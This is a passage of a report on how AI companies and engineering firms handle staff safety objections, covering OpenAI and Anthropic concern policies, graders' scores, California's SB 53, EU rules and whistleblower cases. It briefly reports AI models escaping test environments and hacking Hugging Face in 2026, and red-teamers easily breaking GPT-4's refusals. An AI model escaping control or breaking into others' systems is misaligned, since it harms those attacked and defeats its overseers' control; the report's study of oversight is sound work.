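| 787 suppliers | Ethics complaints | Formal complaints from 2008 | Defects still appearing in 2021 |
| Door plug | Speak Up, ombudsperson for some staff | None known | Plane delivered without the bolts |

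Nobody raised a safety concern about the ignition switch in 2005 or, as far as anyone knows, about the door plug. Better reporting channels would not have changed that. The engineers needed to understand how the switch affected the airbags, and the factory needed a record that the plug had been opened.

At Thiokol, at Volkswagen and on the MAX, engineers objected through their managers or colleagues, outside any formal channel, which is the most common pattern in the table. Each concern reached someone with authority over the decision, or a meeting that could settle the question, but those in charge did not change course. Persuading more engineers to speak would have done little unless it also changed who decided.

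Bickeboeller's complaints are the clearest example of objections that went through a formal channel and had no effect. Mohawk and O'Neill allege the same, though no court has ruled on either account. The remedy in such cases is to change the channel so that someone independent handles the complaint and the company has to answer it on technical grounds.

### What inquiries can't see

Inquiries follow accidents, so they miss the cases in which an engineer's objection prevented one. Suppose that engineers face 1,000 dangerous design flaws. They object to 800, and managers fix 720 of those. That leaves 280 unfixed flaws, of which engineers objected to 80 and nobody mentioned 200. If one in ten of the unfixed flaws causes an accident, there will be 28 accidents, eight of them after a failed objection. Investigators who study all 28 will find no successful objections, even though managers fixed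 90% of the flaws that engineers objected to.

If a better channel leads managers to fix 760 flaws instead of 720, accidents after a failed objection fall from eight to four, but the inquiries into those four will read much like the earlier ones. Inquiries are therefore good evidence of how a device can fail but very poor evidence of how often it does. To measure the improvement, researchers would have to count the flaws that managers fixed.

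Hindsight also distorts the evidence. The House staff called the engineer's question about the single sensor "remarkably prophetic", but they went looking for it because of the crashes. The MAX involved thousands of people making tens of thousands of decisions, according to a book on Boeing quoted in Chary (2024), *Employee Grievance Redressal and Corporate Ethics*. Many other questions must have received correct answers, and nobody has gone back to read them. Chary's study of how Boeing handled complaints has a similar limit, because he deliberately selected statements from three Boeing employees, a lawyer for the crash victims, a congressman and a journalist.

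### Objections that worked

The MAX emails show one small success. At the June 2016 meeting, the reviewers dismissed the question about a faulty sensor but accepted the test pilot's complaint that MCAS was undoing his adjustments, and they decided to raise the angle at which it switched on. The pilot had used the routine fault-tracking system, and the notes describe the change as an "easy fix" with little extra work. The reviewers turned down the more expensive change at the same meeting.

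A much larger decision changed in July 1962, when NASA chose to land on the moon by leaving the main spacecraft in lunar orbit and sending down a small lander. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, believed this was the safest practical method, but senior colleagues preferred other plans. In November 1961 he bypassed his managers and wrote directly to Robert Seamans, one of the agency's top officials, who had the idea properly studied. Other engineers had come to support the plan by the time NASA adopted it, so the letter was not the only cause. Houbolt took the route that an open-door policy promises, and he had months to win the argument, which Thiokol's engineers did not.

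An objection can also be accepted too late. Before the 787 entered service, an FAA engineer warned that its lithium-ion battery needed a fireproof enclosure, but the agency certified the plane without one. After batteries caught fire and the FAA grounded the fleet in 2013, it required a steel box vented to the outside. According to a former colleague, the engineer had originally proposed this.

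## AI companies' concern policies and the law behind them

Outsiders know much less about how AI companies handle staff objections than about how Boeing handled them. But they can read the companies' policies and the laws that some of those policies must satisfy.

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line in April 2024 and published its policy on raising concerns that October. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, this followed a public row over non-disclosure agreements so restrictive that staff seemed to need permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to block reports to regulators. In that first policy, OpenAI (2024) promised an "open door", but only to an employee's own manager. Concerns about launches or research plans went to the team responsible for the subject, which would often be the team that had made the decision.

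### OpenAI's two tracks

The version of 12 January 2026 is 13 pages long, up from three, and handles misconduct and AI safety concerns separately (OpenAI, 2026). Misconduct is a breach of the law or company policy, or a workplace health and safety risk. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, for example because of a gap in testing before a launch.

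| Stage | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First route | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security or Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion at work, then Compliance or Integrity Line |
| Acknowledgement | Aim of two business days | No deadline |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject experts |
| Question to answer | Did anyone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, on enough information? |
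| Possible result | Discipline, changes to policy | No further action, or escalation |
| News for the person who reported | Normally an update within 30 days | Notice that the review has ended |

In the safety track, Compliance may conclude that the appropriate people have made the decision, or are making it, and take the concern no further. Otherwise it may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on the risks of new models) or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation in nature".

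The review therefore examines how people reached a decision, not whether the decision was right. Such a review would catch some serious failures, such as the Challenger launch, which NASA's top officials approved without knowing that Thiokol's engineers had objected. But Boeing's managers had heard the argument for synthetic airspeed and weighed it differently, so a reviewer who asked only whether the right people had enough information could have found no problem. An employee of the nuclear regulator whose managers had heard a concern and disagreed could ask for a panel, a decision from a senior manager and then an appeal. OpenAI promises none of these for an AI safety concern.

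OpenAI treats a breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct only if the breach was intentional. It classifies non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, the rules for assessing severe risks from new models, as an AI safety concern. A researcher's report that the company skipped a required test may therefore get the lighter process, unless there are signs that someone skipped it on purpose.

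OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". In 2013, dissenters at the nuclear regulator reported poor performance reviews more often than any other harm. An OpenAI employee with the same complaint would have to argue that the review was not honest. Contractors can use the policy too. If their concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency, OpenAI tells them to go to their own employer first, although contractors' employers were often the problem at BP.

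Staff may go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes these protected reports from revealing trade secrets, which it still prohibits. That boundary became contentious in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The researchers dispute the accusation.

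### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its own rules

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic handles other wrongdoing under unpublished policies, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI staff who raise concerns and campaigns for companies to publish their policies. Staff can report anonymously through a system from NAVEX, which also supplied Stubben and Welch's hotline data.

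Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves decisions to develop and deploy models. An engineer who thinks a launch broke the rules could therefore be complaining to the person who approved it. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic reduces this problem by promising staff a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Under the December policy, such complaints went to the company's president.

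Anthropic commits to investigating each report promptly, documenting the findings and correcting any breach it confirms. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. This commitment is firmer than OpenAI's on AI safety concerns, and it is easier to make because an investigator can establish whether someone broke a written rule.

But a channel for reporting breaches is limited by what the rules require. Since version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It also calls many of its safety goals public targets that are "not hard commitments". If a researcher believes a model is too dangerous to release but the release breaks no rule, there is no breach to report. Anthropic said in a late 2025 survey that its unpublished policy also covers credible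 safety concerns when no specific rule has been broken, but outsiders can't see how it handles them.

Staff can also express technical disagreement by criticising drafts of Anthropic's Risk Report. The company publishes this report every three to six months, setting out the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. It must ask staff for criticism of the draft before publishing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive this criticism with the report and make the decision. They then pass both to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly puts a scientist's differing opinion into the papers that decision-makers read.

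Anthropic does not promise to answer staff criticism of its Risk Reports. The criticism may also come too late to affect a model's release, because the reports cover models already in use and Anthropic doesn't publish one with every release. It must publish a risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the requirement to ask staff for criticism appears to apply only to the Risk Reports.

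### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what other developers had made public. Google DeepMind relied on Google's general code of conduct, which lists ways to raise a concern and forbids retaliation against employees and contractors. Google counted this code as a public whistleblowing policy in the institute's survey, but the institute did not. Meta's code of conduct mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that outsiders can't access, though Meta's integrity line is on the web.

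xAI, the maker of Grok, had no public policy. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, it listed only violations of law among the concerns that its internal policy covers, so a technical disagreement about a legal but dangerous model would fall outside it. Google said its policy also covered safety concerns that break no specific rule, and pressure to lower safety standards. It reported having AI experts inside its whistleblowing function and a budget to hire others without management's approval. Those are useful resources for settling a technical dispute, but the only evidence for them is Google's own answer.

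Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions in December 2025 about publishing their policies. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, told Transformer that its campaign had also drawn a cease-and-desist letter from an AI company, which he declined to name.

### What the graders measured

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), found that the new version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI may not have caused the changes.

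The policy still gives people no way to appeal an outcome, and it does not show how independent Compliance is from the legal department, HR and executives. It also includes no measures of how well the system works and no regular reporting on its use. AIWI welcomed the new deadlines for replying to staff but did not mention that OpenAI sets them only for misconduct.

AIWI took its standards mainly from the anti-corruption group Transparency International and from European whistleblowing law, and its reviewers were mostly whistleblowing scholars, lawyers and advocates. These standards work well for judging whether a system protects the person who reports, but less well for judging whether a technical objection gets a competent technical answer.

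The Future of Life Institute scored eight companies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria in five groups, then averaged the groups. These are the results for the five American developers, counting Google DeepMind as one:

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
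| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The top three companies' scores are too close to rank, since a small change in how the institute weighted the groups would reorder them. The leading companies score well on receiving concerns but badly on handling them, so their published systems are strongest on the first two steps from concern to decision and weakest on the last two. All eight companies scored zero on eight criteria, including a right of appeal and regular measurement of results.

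Some scores are out of date. Anthropic scored zero on making its policy accessible, but has since published part of it. OpenAI scored zero on acknowledging reports within seven days, but now aims to do so within two business days in misconduct cases.

Other marks depend on generous readings. The institute gave OpenAI full marks for protecting people who go to the media after other routes fail. But OpenAI's survey answer cited only its protection for reports to government agencies, and its 2026 policy mentions protected public disclosure only in the European appendix. The institute's "Ombudsperson Channel" criterion covers whether an outside company operates the reporting line, as with many hotlines, but not whether there is a neutral, confidential adviser. No company that answered the survey listed an ombudsman among those who can receive a report.

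### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and sets extra requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be in the larger group, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Anthropic evidently expects to be covered as well, since its scaling policy refers to separate documents for complying with the Act.

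California's general whistleblower law protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of the Act to the authorities or to a manager. The Act also protects *covered employees*, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", when they report a danger that breaks no law.

It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only part of the safety team. The Act does not cover contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. OpenAI does not limit its anonymous channel to covered employees, which AIWI takes as a sign that the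 company reads the term broadly.

The danger must also come from a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. An AI fault with the record of General Motors' ignition switch would not qualify, because the deaths were spread over many crashes, none of which reached the threshold.

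A large developer has three main obligations to covered employees who report such a danger, or a breach of the Act, internally:

- It must provide a reasonable process for reporting anonymously.
- It must update the employee every month on the status of its investigation and on what it has done.
- It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone whom the report accuses.

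The last two requirements address failures like those at Boeing, where some staff never learned the outcome of their reports and questions about MCAS did not reach the chief engineer. But the law requires only that directors see the concern, not that they respond to it.

OpenAI's policy doesn't fit these rules well. AIWI found no commitment in it to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or the annual notice that the Act lets companies use to inform staff of their rights, though OpenAI may do all of this in practice. A more serious problem is that the Act assumes the company will investigate, while OpenAI says its review of AI safety concerns is not a formal investigation. A court might accept an informal review as the "reasonable internal process" the Act requires, but employees can't tell from the policy what process they will get.

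If an employee who sues over retaliation shows that their report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. This rule would have helped Sneed and the other contractors at BP if such a law had covered them. A judge can also order temporary protection while the case continues.

The fines for retaliation are small. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which is about ten and a half minutes of revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. The maximum for breaching the transparency rules, such as by making false statements about catastrophic risk, is $1 million. An employee's lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than either fine, because a court can award damages. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the Act after its models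 escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Federal and European protection

The United States had no federal whistleblower law for AI staff as of August 2026. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), one federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but it covers only government employees. Laws for private companies mostly address particular kinds of wrongdoing and generally don't cover AI safety warnings.

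Staff who follow their employer's advice and report internally may lose some protection. AIWI notes that under a Supreme Court ruling, the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have also reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It cites figures suggesting that the risk is real. About 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, but such people account for 95% of the retaliation cases the agency has documented. If both figures described the same population, internal reporters would suffer retaliation at

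(0.95 / 0.75) ÷ (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6

times the rate of people who went straight to the agency. The two groups are not the same, so the true ratio is uncertain. Employers also can't punish someone for a confidential report they know nothing about. The figures are a reason for engineers to get legal advice early, which is what AIWI recommends, but they don't show that internal channels are badly run.

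Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect private-sector staff who report a substantial and specific danger, and it sets no threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, also has a whistleblower section. Sayidali and colleagues support Grassley's approach, but their view is not independent of AIWI's because Koch is one of them. New York's general whistleblower law already protects reports of a danger, even if it threatens only one person.

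European staff have broader rights. The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including former employees, job applicants, contractors and those who help them. Under the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, a person may be protected for going public if the company or an authority failed to act in time, or if the public is in imminent danger. Ireland also counts actions that endanger health or safety as wrongdoing. An OpenAI employee in Dublin could therefore be protected for a disclosure that would get a colleague in San Francisco fired. In November 2025, the EU opened a secure tool for reporting breaches of its AI Act.

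### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, a set of voluntary commitments for AI companies. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) One of the four commitments is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

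Koch objects that a company under a voluntary system shares only what it wants to. Koch does not mention giving the auditor power like that of NASA's Technical Authorities or the regulator that kept Millstone shut.

### Who could hold up a release

| Instrument | Who receives a concern | Who could delay or change a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | Compliance and subject experts | Senior leadership or the board, if the concern reaches them |
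| Anthropic, breach of its scaling policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive or, in some cases, a director | The officer and the chief executive; sometimes the board and the trust |
| California's Act | The company, the state attorney general or a federal authority | No clear power; fines |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | The company or a public authority | No power of its own |
| White House accord | No staff channel reported, only an outside auditor or evaluator | No such power reported |

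At both companies, the people who can delay a release would have that power even without a concern policy. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, with the full board, could delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved. But the company's concern policy gives staff no direct route to the committee, so Compliance in effect decides whether the committee hears about a concern.

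Anthropic's board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the danger rival models already pose. Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. In other cases the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Outside reviewers can publish criticism of a Risk Report but can't block a model.

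In California, the Office of Emergency Services collects reports of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general receives whistleblowers' reports. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the emergency services office has no clear power to make companies change course, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. The EU's AI Act goes further than the directive by letting the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

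The federal government may gain the power to stop an AI model, but that power could be hard to use. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who wants more public pressure on AI companies, describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated. To get an order stopping a model, the commerce secretary would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk and that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. By Wiblin's account, the bill would also override most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. An engineer's warning could serve as evidence for such an order, but only if it was specific enough to convince a judge.

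### The missing numbers

AIWI reported in December 2025 that no AI company regularly published how many concerns its staff raised or how those concerns were handled. Anthropic had given some figures informally in a review with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and OpenAI had not committed to publishing any. Large developers probably have this information, since the California Act requires them to share staff reports with their directors every quarter.

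From 2027, the California attorney general must produce an annual summary of reports from covered employees. It will leave out concerns that staff raise only inside their companies, where most disagreements over a release are likely to stay. BP's ombudsman, by comparison, sorted the concerns from Alaska by subject and described some of the repairs that followed.

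## AI staff with safety concerns, and how their setting differs

Without published figures, most of what is known about staff concerns at AI companies comes from people who resigned, leaked information or spoke in public. Outsiders didn't hear about problems that a manager fixed the same week, so the known cases are biased towards failure, as accident inquiries are.

### A tester who went to the board

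Nathan Labenz, a podcaster, has given one of the fullest accounts of escalating a concern at an AI company. In late 2022 he was an OpenAI customer and joined the "red team" that looked for dangers in GPT-4 before its release. In "The AI Whistleblower Initiative", an episode of his podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, he recalled that the team's roughly two dozen testers got little guidance and no response to their reports. OpenAI then gave them a version that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, and they found it trivially easy to break. Labenz worried that models were improving much faster than the means of controlling them, though he did not think GPT-4 itself could do irreversible damage.

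The staff Labenz dealt with accepted his reports but would not answer his questions. He asked friends in AI safety whether he was right to worry, and one suggested going to OpenAI's board. The board member he spoke to was confident of getting access to GPT-4 on request, which suggested to him that the board was poorly informed. OpenAI removed him from the programme almost immediately, saying he had discussed it with outsiders, which he admits.

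His concern reached someone with authority, but he knows of nothing that changed as a result. This is only his own account, and he now donates to AIWI. He had to ask friends for the independent expert opinion that a technical dissent procedure would have provided, and he lost his place for asking them.

### What happened in other cases

In 2026 AIWI published 22 cases of insiders at AI and technology companies who raised concerns. Six of the insiders are named, and 16 spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. The table combines some of these cases with Labenz's and two others.

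| Concern | Route | Decision at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safety testing of GPT-4 (Labenz, 2022) | OpenAI staff, then a director | How to test before release | OpenAI removed him; no known change |
| Security at OpenAI (Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024) | Board | Security measures | OpenAI fired him, but denies that this was why |
| Violent and sexual images from Microsoft's Copilot Designer (Shane Jones, 2024) | Inside the company, then a regulator and the Senate | Whether to keep selling the product | Still on sale, with some safety features updated |
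| Tests cut from months to days (OpenAI staff, 2025) | Press, anonymously | Length of testing | No reported reversal |
| Child sexual abuse material from Grok (xAI staff, 2025) | Safety team inside xAI; other workers to the press | Safeguards on the model | By AIWI's account, xAI did not act on the internal warnings |
| Race to build self-improving AI (Jacob Coxon, 2026) | Resignation and social media | Pace of development | No reported change to a model or release |

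Jones got the clearest change to a product. He complained about images the software was already producing, so people could see the problem without relying on a forecast.

AIWI reports that all six named people tried internal channels first and that some change at the company followed in every case. These cases can't show how often internal warnings succeed, because AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70, and warnings that achieve nothing are less likely to become known. Some of the named cases also date from before 2023, or concern social media or cars.

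People in other industries have followed a similar path. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowers, randomly sampled from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. Half first reported inside their organisation, but over 80% had gone outside it by their last report. At least 17 suffered retaliation, and three more may have. Beri and Baker note that the lists favour famous cases in which the warning succeeded, so these rates may not hold for ordinary employees who raise concerns.

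### Three open letters

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though he risked losing about $2 million in vested shares, 85% of his family's net worth. That June he and others published the "right to warn" letter. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* counts thirteen signers, all described as former OpenAI employees, but AIWI's list includes a former and a current employee of Google DeepMind. According to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, the signers wanted a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising risk-related concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

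OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns four months later. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that its agreements with staff contained no non-disparagement clauses, except some mutual ones. The campaign probably contributed to both changes, which make it easier to raise a concern but are not decisions about a model.

In early 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on AI use. Anthropic had already refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signers were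 opposing a decision their own managers were considering, so the letter is a better example of dissent than the larger one that followed in July.

That letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. A list of signers saved on GitHub on the day of publication, 28 July 2026 (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes estimates based on LinkedIn headcounts that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

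The letter is a poor test of whether staff can disagree with management, because management agreed with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. OpenAI endorsed it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 signers (24%) withheld their names. Some may have feared their employers, and others may just have wanted to avoid attention online.

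It is also hard to credit the letter with any pause in development. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work that summer just after their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Altman said the breach of Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, and OpenAI disclosed that breach a week before the letter came out. By 28 August the company was training a much more powerful model, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

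Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter as an Anthropic researcher, resigned about six weeks later. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and that neither was acting responsibly. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. An internal channel could not easily have settled his objection, because he opposed the company's whole strategy rather than one model or test.

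### What AI staff know about their channels

The main figures on whether AI staff know and trust their internal channels come from an anonymous AIWI survey. AIWI's Karl Koch gave early results on The Cognitive Revolution in 2025:

- 55% worked at a company that said it had a whistleblowing policy but did not know the policy existed.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge how serious a risk was.
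- Over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- Nobody was confident that the government would understand a report and act on it.

Koch gave no sample size. AIWI recruited respondents through its own network and a public call, so people who already worried about their employers may have been more likely to answer. A figure of 55% requires at least 11 respondents. If there were only 11, the true share of staff unaware of their policy could be anywhere from 23% to 83%. The unanimous distrust of government would also be weak evidence, because even if one insider in ten trusted the government, a sample of 11 would have a 31% chance of including none of them.

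Even so, the contrast with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is large, where 91% of staff knew of the dissent procedures in 2012. AIWI's respondents also described fears like those of workers at Boeing and BP. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using official channels. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports a former insider's claim that managers would automatically learn who had taken the whistleblowing training. But AIWI had an "okay" impression of the system at one unnamed company.

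TIME reported that some employees of AI companies instead shared safety worries privately with the outside researchers behind a 2024 report by the firm Gladstone AI. The firm's chief executive called the project a "de-facto clearing house" for such concerns.

Better figures may come from a newer survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University. It is open to staff at six leading developers and includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to screen out impostors. AIWI has not yet published the results.

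### How the setting differs from engineering

Researchers have directly tested few of the differences between AI companies and the engineering organisations studied so far, so most of the comparison is inference.

| Feature of AI companies | Likely effect on a concern channel | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns about uncertain future harm | Weakens it | Insiders' survey answers |
| Few settled standards | Weakens it | Mostly reasoning |
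| Fast releases | Weakens it | Leaks about testing, and reasoning |
| Pay in company shares | Weakens it | One documented case, and reasoning |
| Confidentiality | Weakens it | Several documented cases |
| Staff who can find other work | Could go either way | A few careers, and reasoning |
| Open internal debate | Strengthens it, at least for general warnings | Public statements by staff |
| Safety teams with a part in release decisions | Strengthens it if they are independent | Reasoning from NASA |

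Thiokol's engineers also faced an uncertain risk, but it concerned one seal, and they had some test data on it. AI staff may worry about how a model will behave in situations that nobody can yet reproduce. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so "when it matters". Estimates of the overall danger differ. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. A panel of experts could not settle this difference by checking a calculation. One senior member of a safety team told Koch that the difficulty of judging risks was an extremely high barrier to speaking up. Junior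 staff often rated it lower.

Settled standards would give a dissenter something to cite. Troy Pruett, who objected to the long generator repair at Palo Verde, could show that the regulator had exceeded its own 14-day guideline. He lost, but the panel had to acknowledge that the regulator had done so. AI staff mostly have to rely on their employer's rules, which the employer can rewrite. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Labenz mentioned that Anthropic had revised its scaling policy a couple of days before launching a major model, which he found odd but not necessarily wrong.

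Formal procedures are also slow compared with AI releases. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expects new models that significantly raise the stakes "every couple of weeks", while the nuclear regulator allows about 27 weeks to decide a differing opinion. Testing has also become shorter. The OpenAI staff who spoke to the press in 2025 said that testers had once found dangerous capabilities only after two months of a six-month testing period, and that some later tests took days and used earlier versions than the ones released. Outside the leading AI companies, the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research wanted to add safeguards but could not, partly because their organisations rewarded speed.

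A company can undo an AI release more easily than NASA could undo a launch. Export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks in 2026, and OpenAI shut down the research model involved in the Hugging Face attack, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Acting on a concern a month late could therefore still limit the harm, unless the company has published the model for anyone to download.

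Shares give staff a reason to keep quiet about a problem that could delay a valuable product, and they give the managers who hear the concern the same reason, often with far more money at stake. If a delay lowered the share price by 1%, an engineer with $2 million in shares would lose $20,000, and an executive with $500 million would lose $5 million. Both would also lose money in a disaster, but only to the extent that it hurt the company rather than the public.

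A stock market listing could weaken this hold on staff, since they can eventually sell their shares and leave. It could also create a new legal route, because, as Koch points out, a company that tells investors it follows a safety policy and doesn't may be committing securities fraud. Nolan reported that Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and that OpenAI was preparing one too.

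Confidentiality can weaken internal channels in a less obvious way. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses restrict only some public disclosures and allow reports to managers and regulators. But Davis found that engineers who disagreed with a manager usually brought in other people who knew the problem, and secrecy makes that harder. Labenz lost his place as a tester for consulting others. According to Labenz, a former OpenAI employee said he often could not tell the person next to him what he was working on. Staff who can't see one another's work are also less likely to notice a problem.

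Anonymity may offer less protection at an AI company too. AIWI's collection includes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had used a special version of ChatGPT to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents, to identify possible sources. That system targeted leaks to the press, but it may still worry an employee who is thinking of filing an anonymous concern.

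Well-known AI researchers can find other work more easily than most engineers. Daniel Ziegler signed the "right to warn" letter as a former OpenAI researcher and was working at Anthropic by 2026. Three of AIWI's six named whistleblowers founded organisations that work on AI accountability. By contrast, Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases but remained unemployed. The advantage probably does not extend to the contract workers who label data. It can also make internal channels less effective, because worried researchers who can easily leave have less reason to stay and argue, and each departure leaves the company with one fewer person to object to its next release.

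Open debate is the best-documented advantage. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote publicly that Coxon was right. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Neel Nanda signed the "right to warn" letter as a Google DeepMind employee in 2024 and was still at Google when he signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later. Two Boeing managers probably would not have publicly agreed with a colleague who had just resigned over the MAX. But Anthropic's leaders also warn that AI could be catastrophic, so Hubinger and Marks were not contradicting them, and publicly opposing a particular launch would be riskier.

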